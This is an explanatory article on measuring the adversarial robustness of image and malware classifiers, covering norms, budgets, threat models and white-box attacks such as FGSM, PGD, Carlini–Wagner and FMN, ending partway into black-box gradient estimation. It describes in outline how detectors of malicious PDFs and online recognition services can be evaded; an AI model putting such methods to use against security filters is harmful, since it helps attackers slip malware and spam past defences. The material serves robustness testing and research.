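# Measuring adversarial robustness: testing classifiers with small input changes

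## What is an adversarial example, and why can so small a change alter the answer?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or photographs into cats, trucks and so on. Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many numbers (the parameters, or weights) that a training procedure adjusts to fit labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a classifier get it wrong, without changing its correct label. A typical case is a photograph that still plainly shows a cat but that the network now labels "dog".

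Adversarial robustness is a classifier's resistance to such alterations. Researchers measure it by running an attack, a procedure that searches for adversarial examples, and recording how often it succeeds and how large a change it needs. Robustness matters in practice because people who write malware or spam have an incentive to look for inputs that a filter misclassifies. It also interests scientists, because a network that labels 95% of new photographs correctly but fails on near-copies of them has evidently learned something other than what its designers intended.

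### The vocabulary of a test

CIFAR-10, a public collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is commonly used to test classifiers. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so a classifier takes in 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. It returns a score for each class, and the highest score decides the label. If "cat" scores 2.3, "dog" 2.1 and everything else less, the label is "cat". The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label switches, such as images where "cat" and "dog" tie for the highest score. Every possible image can be treated as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, which the boundary divides into regions. An adversarial example lies just across the boundary from the original photograph.

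The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original. If one colour value goes from 0.50 to 0.52, the perturbation at that place is 0.02. A norm is a rule for boiling all those differences down to one size, and four are in common use. Suppose a perturbation changes only three values, by +0.1, −0.2 and +0.2:

| Norm | What it measures | Size in this example |
|---|---|---|
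| L0 | how many values change | 3 |
| L1 | the sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.5 |
| L2 | the straight-line distance between the two inputs | 0.3 |
| L-infinity | the largest single change | 0.2 |

The budget, epsilon, is the largest perturbation a test allows, measured in a stated norm. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L-infinity. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so each of the 3,072 values in an image can change by up to 8, about 3% of the range. An image's minimum distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its label. An image with a minimum distance of 5/255 can fail a test at 8/255 but not one at 3/255.

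A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, is allowed to change and wants to achieve. In a white-box test, the attacker has the model's parameters and gradients, as anyone who downloads an open model does. The gradient is the list of rates at which an output changes as each input value changes; an entry of 0.5 means that raising that value by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.005. In a black-box test, the attacker sees only the outputs, like a customer who uploads images to an online service and reads the labels it returns. Sending one image and receiving its answer counts as one query. An adversarial example transfers when it is made on one model and also works on another, as when an image built to fool a downloaded network also fools the online service.

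Three percentages summarise the outcome. Suppose a classifier labels 940 of 1,000 unaltered test images correctly, and an attack then finds adversarial examples for 470 of those 940. Clean accuracy is 94%. The attack success rate is 470 out of 940, or 50%. Robust accuracy, the share of all 1,000 images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack, is 47%. The gap between clean and robust accuracy can be much larger. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% at the 8/255 budget for a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network.

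### How researchers found the problem

Spammers were disguising telltale words long before anyone studied such attacks on neural networks, and early research on evasion dealt mostly with simple linear filters. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first presented in 2013) gave a general method for attacking any classifier whose output has a usable gradient. The attacker changes a malicious input by following the gradient towards "legitimate", and stops at a fixed distance from the original input.

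Biggio and colleagues mainly tested detectors that identified malicious PDF files by counting the keywords in a file's structure. Removing content from a PDF tends to corrupt it, while adding content is easy, so the attack could only add keywords, up to a set number (a limit on the L1 norm of the change). Adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear detector, and the files remained malicious. Biggio and colleagues also tried an attacker who could not look inside the detector. This attacker trained a stand-in on 100 files labeled by the real detector and attacked the stand-in instead. The success rate against the real detector dropped only slightly.

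Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the name "adversarial examples" and showed how small the changes could be in image recognition. For a given image and a chosen wrong label, they looked for the smallest perturbation, measured by L2 length, that produced that label while keeping all pixel values in the permitted range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an approximate optimiser. It found a hard-to-notice adversarial example for every image they tried on every network. In one set of examples, the image classifier AlexNet labelled unrelated photographs "ostrich" after an average distortion of about 0.0065, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

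The researchers had expected each network to have its own accidental weak spots, so they were surprised that images altered to fool one network could also fool another. Images of handwritten digits altered to fool one small network, with an average distortion of 0.065, also fooled a second network of a different size 20.3% of the time. Random noise of strength 0.1 fooled that second network on none of the images. For some other pairs of models the rate was only 2 or 3%, but altered images still fooled a second network even when the two networks had no training images in common.

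A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a cause and a one-step attack based on it, the fast gradient sign method. Changing each pixel value by 0.007, the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can store, altered the label that Google's network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph of a panda.

### Why random noise misses what a search finds

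Adding random noise and counting the errors is a poor way to test a classifier's stability. Szegedy and colleagues covered handwritten digits with noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, and a network still labelled 51% correctly. When they instead made changes chosen to cause errors, at about one sixteenth of that strength, the network labelled none correctly.

A linear classifier shows why. Its score is a weighted sum of the input values, w·x, and the label depends on whether the score is above or below a threshold. If an attacker can change each value by at most epsilon, the score rises most when every value changes by the full epsilon with the same sign as its weight, because all the contributions then add up. Opposite signs lower it by the same amount. The size of the shift is epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights, or the L1 norm of w. If the signs are chosen at random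 instead, the contributions mostly cancel, so the average shift is zero and its typical size is epsilon times the L2 norm of w.

Suppose a classifier has 3,072 input values, each with a weight of 0.01, and epsilon is 8/255, or about 0.031. The L1 norm of w is 30.72, so the directed shift is about 0.96. The L2 norm is about 0.554, so the random shift is typically about 0.017. The directed shift is about 55 times as large. If the threshold is 0.5 away from the current score, a directed change can cross it using about half of epsilon, while a random change would need to produce a shift nearly 29 times its typical size, which never happens in practice.

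With equal weights, the ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with image size. It is about 388 for the common format of 224 × 224 colour pixels. Equal weights give the largest possible ratio. If nearly all the weight were on a single input, noise would work about as well as a search, but image classifiers spread their weight over many pixels.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, looked for the same gap in trained networks. They split CIFAR-10 into two-class problems and found adversarial examples for about 90% of test images. For each vulnerable image, they drew 2,000 random perturbations, up to a set multiple of the successful attack's length, and counted the image as failing if any of them changed the label. Only 0.17% of these images failed at twice the attack's length, 2.57% at five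 times and 40.57% at ten times. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the standard network ResNet50 was vulnerable on 94.2% of images, and only 2.5% of those failed under random noise at ten times the attack's length.

Sutton and colleagues also prove that for a point near a flat piece of boundary, the chance that a random perturbation crosses it shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Real boundaries are probably not that flat. If they were, there would be almost no failures in 3,072 dimensions even at ten times the length, so the 41% suggests that the boundary bends towards some images, or that the attack missed a shorter route across it. Either way, a classifier can pass thousands of noise trials on an image and still have an adversarial example close by.

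### Competing explanations

The linear example explains why a directed change is more effective than a random one, but not why trained networks, which are not linear, are so vulnerable. Salvatore and colleagues reviewed more than a decade of proposed explanations and concluded that researchers have not reached a consensus.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close enough to linear for the arithmetic above to apply. Designers favour components that behave linearly over wide ranges because they make networks easier to train. Three findings support the argument. Their one-step attack, which treats the network as if it were linear, raised the error rate of a deep network on handwritten digits to 89.4%. As they moved an image further along the attack direction, its class scores changed in nearly straight lines, so the errors filled broad regions rather than isolated pockets. When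 a deep network and a simple linear classifier both mislabelled an altered image, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, as one would expect if the deep network resembled the linear one.

They also tested the idea that each network has its own quirks, which averaging would remove. An ensemble of twelve networks still misclassified 91.1% of the altered images. But near-linearity cannot be the full explanation. Salvatore and colleagues point out that attacks that take many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time, succeed more often than the one-step attack, whereas the extra steps would not help on a truly linear function.

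Researchers have studied mathematically whether small adversarial perturbations must exist for whole families of networks. They began with fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next, with weights drawn at random. Several proofs since 2020 show that a perturbation of about 1/√d of the input's length is enough to change the answer of these networks, where d is the number of input values. Convolutional networks, which are commonly used to classify images, apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image and were harder to analyse. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, show that a perturbation of the same relative size is enough for them too, and that a single gradient step finds it with probability at least 0.95.

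In outline, their argument needs three facts about a two-class network whose label is the sign of its output, each of which holds with high probability:

- The output at the given input is no further than some constant *a* from zero.
- The gradient there has length at least *C*.
- Within a distance of 2*a*/*C*, the gradient changes by no more than *C*/3.

Following the gradient over that distance therefore moves the output by at least 2*a*/*C* × 2*C*/3 = 4*a*/3, which is more than *a*, so the sign flips. The distance does not grow with the size of the image, but the length of a typical input grows as √d, so the change becomes smaller relative to the input as images get larger.

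The theorem applies to networks with random weights, as they are before training starts. The number of layers must be fixed, layer widths must stay within limits, and the activation function (the nonlinear step between layers) must be smooth, which excludes the widely used ReLU. The theorem does not directly apply to trained networks, but it shows that fragility does not require flawed training data, since these networks have not been trained on any data.

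In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) instead attribute adversarial examples mainly to the data. They call a pattern in the input a useful feature if it correlates with the correct label, and a robust one if that correlation holds under the worst perturbation within the budget. Training rewards any useful feature, whether or not people can see it. If photographs contain faint patterns that predict the class, a network will use them, and an attacker can change them to indicate a different class without visibly changing the image.

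The best evidence in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" comes from an experiment on CIFAR-10. For each training image, the experiment picked another class at random, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network output that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. In a harsher version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently predicted the wrong class, yet the new network still got 43.7% right. The perturbations must have carried real information about the classes. This also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because separate networks trained on similar photographs would pick up the same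 faint patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that this was the only cause, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how many adversarial examples it explains. They attacked one network and tested the resulting images on four others that differed only in their random starting weights. If the four also shifted towards the wrong class, the perturbation had probably altered a feature that the networks shared. If their outputs moved by less than a tenth of the normal gap between the two classes, it had more likely exploited a flaw specific to the first network, which they call an adversarial bug. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% of successful attacks fell below this cut-off at a budget of 1/255, compared with 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The percentages depend on the cut-off they chose (a stricter one lowers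 the first to 23.1%), but the share fell steeply as the budget grew under every cut-off they tried, so the main cause may depend on the budget.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) argues that the way a network arranges what it has learned can make it vulnerable. Networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions to keep them apart, so the concepts overlap and changing one disturbs others. One common ImageNet classifier, for example, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 internal numbers. In small artificial networks where they could control the overlap, the researchers predicted the most effective perturbation from the geometry alone, and the attacks they ran matched it closely. Attack transfer between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangements became more alike. The researchers describe overlap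 as a sufficient cause of vulnerability but not a necessary one.

Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They collected images that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence and estimated in how many independent directions those images vary. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, they vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image, so a small change is enough to move any dog image into the "cat" region. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions, though even the most robust had regions of about 250 dimensions. Some of this correlation between dimension and fragility could come from the sampling method. Each sample began as random noise, which already varies in every direction, and a slight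 change to that noise is enough for a fragile network to label it "cat" with confidence.

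## How is the change found when the tester can see inside the model?

A tester who has a model's parameters can run a forward pass, which turns an image into class scores, and then a backward pass. The backward pass works back through the layers to find the gradient of a quantity computed from those scores with respect to the image's values. For a CIFAR-10 image, one backward pass gives all 3,072 entries of the gradient. White-box attacks use these entries to decide which way to move each value. The attacks differ mainly in which quantity they increase or decrease and in how they limit the size of the change.

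### Two problems to solve

A tester can set a limit on the size of the change and look for the most damaging change within it, or look for the smallest change that alters the classifier's label. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts gradient-based attacks into these two families.

For the fixed-budget problem, let x be the original input, y its correct label and δ the perturbation. Let L be a loss function, a single number that grows as the model does worse on the correct label. The tester then tries to

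maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

The double bars stand for size in the chosen norm, and the last condition keeps every pixel value in its permitted range. The formula uses the loss in place of the predicted label because the loss changes smoothly. The label is constant on each side of the decision boundary and jumps at the boundary, so it has no useful gradient. The tester checks afterwards whether the label has changed.

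For the minimum-distance problem, the tester tries to

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to label(x + δ) ≠ y and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

Finding the smallest change that makes the model misclassify each image gives the robust accuracy at every budget, because the model fails at budget ε on exactly those images where the size of that change is ε or less. With a fixed-budget attack, the tester has to run the search again for each new budget.

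Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong class t, such as "dog" for a photograph of a cat. The fixed-budget version minimises L(x + δ, t), and the minimum-distance version requires label(x + δ) = t. A tester who would accept any error can also target every wrong class in turn and keep the result closest to x. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for this procedure.

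A large comparison supports targeted attacks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran one attack untargeted from five random starting points, then targeted it at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. On 35 of 36 models for photographs, robust accuracy was lower under the targeted runs, by up to 12.5 percentage points. Part of this difference may come from running nine searches instead of five. On handwritten digits, the untargeted attack usually did better.

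### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every input value by the whole budget in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and "sign" replaces each positive entry with +1 and each negative entry with −1, leaving zeros unchanged. If the loss were linear, no other change within an L-infinity budget would raise it more. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) says one reason so many studies use L-infinity budgets is that they allow the widest range of perturbations for the same ε. A perturbation with an L2 length of 0.03 always fits an L-infinity budget of 0.03, because it cannot change any single value by more than that. Changing thousands of values by 0.03 each also fits the L-infinity budget, but the L2 length of that change is much greater than 0.03.

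A classifier with two input values, a and b, is small enough to attack by hand. Suppose it returns class 1 when the score 2a − b is positive and class 2 otherwise. The input (0.3, 0.4) has a score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so its label is class 1. The gradient of the score is (2, −1) everywhere, so lowering a and raising b both lower the score. A signed step of 0.1 changes the input to (0.2, 0.5), which has a score of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the label changes to class 2.

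That step was longer than necessary. Lowering a and raising b by the same amount e reduces the score by 3e, so e = 0.2/3, or about 0.067, is enough to reach the boundary. This is the input's minimum distance in L-infinity. For L2 the shortest route follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, so a changes twice as much as b. The distance is the score divided by the length of the gradient, 0.2/√5, or about 0.089. The cheapest change is different again if only the total change counts, or only the number of changed values:

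| Norm | Smallest change to (a, b) | Size |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (−0.067, +0.067) | 0.067 |
| L2 | (−0.08, +0.04) | 0.089 |
| L1 | (−0.1, 0) | 0.1 |
| L0 | (−0.1, 0) | 1 value |

In a neural network the gradient changes as the input changes, so these short calculations give only estimates. A single long step also uses only the gradient at its starting point, and it can overshoot. For example, if a network mislabels an image only when the change is between 0.02 and 0.025, a step of 8/255 (about 0.031) is too large to cause the error. Carlini and Wagner point out that the method was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation.

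### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the long step with many short ones and computes a new gradient before each. (The name comes from the general method for minimising a function, although here the attack climbs.) Aleksander Madry and colleagues made it the standard white-box attack in 2018. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, gives a typical recipe for an L-infinity budget:

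1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to each input value, to get a starting point inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss there, and move each value by a step size α in the direction of its sign.
3. If any value is now more than ε from the original, move it back to the limit. This is the projection. Then clip any value below 0 or above 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
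5. Run the whole search again from other random starting points, and count the image as a failure for the model if any run changes its label.

Written as a formula, steps 2 and 3 are

x(k+1) = P(x(k) + α · sign(∇L(x(k), y))),

where x(k) is the input after k steps and P is the projection. If a pixel value was originally 0.50, the budget is 0.03 and a step takes the value to 0.54, the projection returns it to 0.53. For an L2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε and keeps its direction.

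With a budget of 0.1, a step size of 0.025 and no random start, each PGD step lowers the two-value classifier's score by 0.075. The score goes from 0.2 to 0.125, then 0.05, then −0.025, so the label changes at the third step. The fourth step reaches the edge of the budget at (0.2, 0.5), and the projection undoes every step after that. PGD ends at the same point as the one-step method because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere. A network's gradient varies with the input, so short steps can follow a curved route to a higher loss than a single step reaches.

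PGD uses random starts because a loss can have many separate peaks, and a search that only climbs may get stuck on a low one. Durgule reports that Madry and colleagues found that runs from different starting points ended at similarly high losses, and that they took this as a sign that PGD comes close to the worst case that a gradient-based search can find.

Whether the steps suit the budget matters more than how many there are. Durgule used 20 steps of 0.25ε from three starting points. Twenty steps can cover 5ε in total, while the allowed range for each value is only 2ε wide, so the search can cross the whole range and still make adjustments. On the study's small clothing classifiers, the loss stopped rising before the twentieth step.

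Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven different fixed step sizes and found that the loss usually levelled off after a few steps. Only extremely small steps kept it rising for longer, and they did not give better results. The best step size also varied from model to model. Their alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step and goes back to the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. With the same number of steps and cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD did better than the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models.

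### Which loss to maximise

Most attacks originally used cross-entropy, the loss that developers use for training. The softmax function first converts the model's scores z into probabilities p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over all classes. Cross-entropy is then −log p(y), where y is the correct class. It is near zero when p(y) is near 1 and grows as p(y) falls. If "cat" scores 2.3, "dog" scores 2.1 and the other classes have negligible probability, the probabilities are 55% and 45%, and the cross-entropy for a cat photograph is about 0.6.

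The trouble lies in the gradient, which is

∇CE = −(1 − p(y)) ∇z(y) + Σ p(i) ∇z(i),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. The part with ∇z(y) lowers the correct class's score, and the remaining terms raise the others. With only "cat" and "dog", the expression simplifies to p(dog) × (∇z(dog) − ∇z(cat)). The direction is the useful one, but the probability of the wrong class scales its length. That factor is 0.45 when the scores are 0.2 apart, and about 0.000000002 when they are 20 apart.

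The gradient's length matters even for an attack that uses only its signs, because computers round numbers. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a gap of 20 makes p(cat) round to exactly 1, so 1 − p(cat) becomes zero and the search loses the part of the gradient that lowers "cat". At a gap of 110, p(dog) rounds to zero as well. Every entry of the gradient then has a value and sign of zero, so PGD leaves the input unchanged.

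A model with a large gap can still be easy to fool. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 100 turns a gap of 0.2 into a gap of 20, but every input keeps its label and every adversarial example still works. Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD against a CIFAR-10 model whose cross-entropy gradient was zero for nearly every pixel value, and the attack achieved almost nothing. Dividing the scores by a constant, which also changes no label, made the same attack much more successful.

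The difference-of-scores loss avoids the softmax altogether:

CW(x, y) = max z(i) − z(y), with the maximum over the wrong classes.

People often call this loss the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner. For the cat photograph, it is z(dog) − z(cat) = 2.1 − 2.3 = −0.2, and it becomes positive exactly when the model's predicted label becomes wrong. Its gradient, ∇z(dog) − ∇z(cat), isn't multiplied by a probability that could shrink it, so it gives a direction however confident the model is.

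Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, show how much the choice of loss can matter. They ran 100-step PGD with different losses against the CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein had rescaled, which had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Robust accuracy was 79.12% with cross-entropy, which would make the model look outstanding, but 40.07% with the CW loss. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, gave an only slightly lower figure of 39.77%.

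This was an extreme case. On the other 14 CIFAR-10 models that Yu and colleagues tested with an L-infinity budget, the two losses gave results within three points of each other. Cross-entropy did slightly better on three of them, possibly because the CW loss uses only two of the scores. Yu and colleagues therefore keep cross-entropy but first divide all the scores by the gap between the highest two, then multiply them by a factor recomputed at every step to keep the rounding error small. The rescaled loss gave 40.12% on the problematic model and beat or matched plain cross-entropy on all the others.

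Defensive distillation, a way of training networks to resist attacks, reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the improvement to the size of the network's scores, which the training had greatly increased. When they shrank the scores and made two other small changes to a standard attack, the attack produced a chosen wrong label on 96.4% of handwritten digits, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average.

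The CW loss still depends on the scale of the scores, so an extreme rescaling could in principle cause trouble for it too. Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio loss (DLR; "logits" is another word for the raw scores) removes this dependence by dividing the difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, which cancels any common factor. Across the L-infinity models in their comparison, PGD with its best fixed setting left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with CW and 50.47% with DLR. DLR was a safer choice than CW despite their similar averages, because CW was up to 21 points worse on individual models and never more than 5 points better.

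### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner designed their attack for the minimum-distance problem. The requirement that the label must change is hard for an optimiser to handle, so they turned it into a penalty. In the L2 version, for a target class t, the attack tries to

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max(max z(i) − z(t), −κ)

and the inner maximum is over all classes other than t. With κ = 0, the penalty f is positive while some other class outscores the target, and zero once the target leads. From then on only the distance term has any effect, and it pulls the image back towards the original until the target is about to lose its lead. A tester who wants a more confident error can set κ above zero, which requires the target to lead by that margin.

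The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the search stays close to the original and never changes the label, while a c that is too large changes the label with a bigger perturbation than necessary. On handwritten digits, values below 0.1 rarely worked, and values above 1 always worked but gave larger perturbations. The attack finds a good value by binary search, trying a smaller c after a success and a larger one after a failure.

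Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them after every step can interfere with optimisers that use information from earlier steps, so Carlini and Wagner write each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, any value of w gives a valid pixel. At the end, the attack rounds each value to a whole number from 0 to 255. The perturbations are so small that rounding can undo their effect. If it does, a further search changes one pixel value at a time until the attack works again. To avoid poor local solutions, the attack also starts from several random points, none further from the original image than the closest adversarial example found so far.

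Carlini and Wagner chose the penalty after comparing seven candidates on 1,000 random cases. Two candidates used the same difference formula, one on probabilities and the other on raw scores, so comparing them isolates the effect of the softmax. With randomly chosen target classes, the version with probabilities succeeded in 44% of cases and the version with raw scores succeeded in all of them. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but its average L2 distance was 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the difference of raw scores. The gradient of cross-entropy was about 500,000 times as large at the nearest adversarial example as at the original image. A value of c large enough to move the search away from the original image was therefore far too large once the search reached the boundary.

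### Shrinking the budget during the search

The Carlini–Wagner attack is slow because its binary search over c requires a complete run for each new value. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduced the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which solves the minimum-distance problem in a single run. FMN works like PGD, except that the budget ε changes during the search. It alternates between two operations.

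One operation adjusts the budget. Until the search finds an adversarial example, it estimates the distance to the boundary as if the model were linear, dividing the correct class's current lead by a norm of the gradient. On the two-value classifier with an L-infinity budget, this gives the exact answer, 0.2/3, on the first attempt. In a network, it gives an estimate that the search keeps revising. Once the search has found an adversarial example, it cuts the budget by a small fraction after each success and raises it by the same fraction after each failure. If the budget is 0.030 and the fraction is 5%, a success cuts the budget to 0.0285, and a failure then raises it to just under 0.030. The fraction shrinks over time, so the budget swings less and settles near the distance to the boundary.

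The other operation is a PGD step within the current budget. It moves the input along the gradient of the difference of scores, then projects the result back into the budget and clips it to valid pixel values. Pintor and colleagues chose this difference because it is less affected than cross-entropy when the model is very confident. The attack keeps the smallest successful perturbation it has found. A targeted attack differs only in comparing the target class's score with the highest of the other scores. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes a version that begins with no limit on the perturbation, so that the attack can explore freely in its early steps.

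On three CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attacks, FMN took an average of only 14 to 22 steps to get within 10% of the L-infinity distance it found after 1,000 steps. Pintor and colleagues also compared FMN with PGD on two ImageNet networks, giving each attack 1,000 steps. At a very small L-infinity budget of 0.0004, FMN succeeded on 55.2% of images for one network and PGD on 51.0%. Both attacks succeeded on 49.0% for the other network. FMN did slightly worse than some other minimum-distance attacks on a few defended digit classifiers. Pintor and colleagues suspect that those classifiers have noisy gradients, or scores that are nearly flat around the original images.

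A more recent attack combines this moving budget with Auto-PGD. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) call it APGDmin in *Adversarial Frontiers*. It takes its first budget from the same linear estimate and, like FMN, shrinks or expands the budget after each step. At Auto-PGD's checkpoints, it can halve the step size and return to the best adversarial example so far. Scionis and colleagues made it one of the main components of the attack ensembles they built for fixed limits on computation.

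### What a search costs

Running times depend on the hardware, so researchers often count forward and backward passes instead. Each step of a gradient attack normally takes one of each. The table gives the passes needed for one image, leaving out the final check of the label:

| Attack | Settings | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | one budget | 1 | 1 |
| PGD | 20 steps from 3 starts (Durgule) | 60 | 60 |
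| APGDmin | 500 steps (Scionis and colleagues) | 500 | 500 |
| FMN | 1,000 steps (Pintor and colleagues) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 20 values of c, 10,000 steps each (Carlini and Wagner) | 200,000 | 200,000 |

With these settings, attacking the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 takes 1.2 million passes for PGD and 4 billion for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Carlini and Wagner chose 10,000 steps for completeness, but in 92% of cases the optimiser came within 5% of its best result within 1,000 steps.

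Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 passes per image. They scored each attack from 0 to 100 by how closely its distances matched the smallest that any attack had found. On CIFAR-10 with L-infinity distances, they repeated the fast gradient sign method at different perturbation budgets to find the smallest one that worked. This search took 40 forward and 20 backward passes and scored 62.9. Auto-PGD used 775 forward and 755 backward passes and scored 97.5. The fast gradient sign method is useful for a quick check, but it misses many smaller perturbations.

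The same attack can also score very differently across software libraries. Auto-PGD scored about 91 on CIFAR-10 with L1 distances in its original code, but 26 in a library that by default started it from five random points instead of one. The extra starts used up the allowance before the search could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet with L-infinity distances, it scored 39.1 in the original code and 97.0 in one library. The original code used cross-entropy by default and the library used the DLR loss, which probably explains at least part of the gap. A test report that names only the attack therefore omits settings that can greatly change the score.

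### What a success or a failure proves

If an attack changes an image's label with a perturbation of size 0.02, the image's minimum distance is at most 0.02, however crude the attack was. Anyone with the altered image can confirm the result with one forward pass. Every distance that an attack finds is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum. For the same reason, the robust accuracy measured in a test is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

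A failed search does not by itself show whether an adversarial example exists within the budget. On the two-value classifier, suppose a tester allows a budget of 0.05 and PGD uses all of it. The search ends at (0.25, 0.45), where the score is still 0.05 and the label has not changed. No adversarial example exists within this budget, because the minimum distance is 0.067. Now suppose the tester allows a budget of 0.1 but runs only five steps of 0.01. The search ends at the same point, although adversarial examples do exist within the larger budget. The tester can distinguish the two cases only by calculating the minimum distance exactly, which is rarely practical for a large network.

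Agreement between several attacks is weaker evidence of a model's robustness if the attacks work in similar ways. Yu and colleagues report that six different 100-step gradient attacks left one CIFAR-10 model with robust accuracies between 47.05% and 48.69%. AutoAttack reduced the same model's accuracy to 39.76%, more than seven percentage points below the lowest of those results.

The steps were probably too short in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026), which tested a classifier that identifies phishing websites from 30 numerical features. Its clean accuracy was about 91%. At the largest L-infinity budget, 0.3, the fast gradient sign method reduced accuracy to 30%, while PGD, normally the stronger attack, left it near 72%. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute this to the way the projection interacts with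 the scaling of the features. But their PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move each feature by at most 0.1 from its starting value, a third of the budget. The 72% is therefore poor evidence of how well the classifier withstands changes of 0.3. The one-step attack showed that its robust accuracy at that budget is no higher than about 30%.

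## How is it found when the tester sees only the system's answers?

Companies that offer image recognition over the internet usually keep their models' parameters private, so a tester cannot compute the gradients that white-box attacks rely on. The tester can instead use one of three kinds of attack. If the service returns a confidence score for each class, a score-based attack can use the changes in those scores from one query to the next. If the service returns only its top label, a label-only attack (also called "hard-label" or "decision-based") can still locate the decision boundary and move along it. A transfer attack builds the adversarial example on a model the tester does have, then tries it on the service.

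Queries take time and usually cost money, so the tester limits the number of queries for each image as well as the size of the perturbation. This maximum number of queries is called the query budget.

### Estimating the gradient from confidence scores

The simplest way to estimate a gradient is to change one input value at a time and see how the confidence changes. A full estimate takes about one query for each colour value, which is about 3,072 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and about 150,000 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. The attack needs a new estimate at every step.

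In 2018, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues reduced this cost by changing all the values at once. Their attack draws a random direction u and sends two queries, one with the image shifted slightly along u and one with it shifted the same distance the opposite way. If p is the probability of the class in question and σ sets the size of the shift, n such pairs give the estimate

∇p(x) ≈ (1/(2σn)) Σ [p(x + σu(i)) − p(x − σu(i))] u(i).

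Directions that raise the probability get positive weights in the sum and those that lower it get negative weights, so the average tends to point roughly along the true gradient. The attack then takes an ordinary PGD step, using this estimate in place of the gradient. A few dozen pairs give only a rough estimate, but a step can make progress even if its direction is only approximately right.

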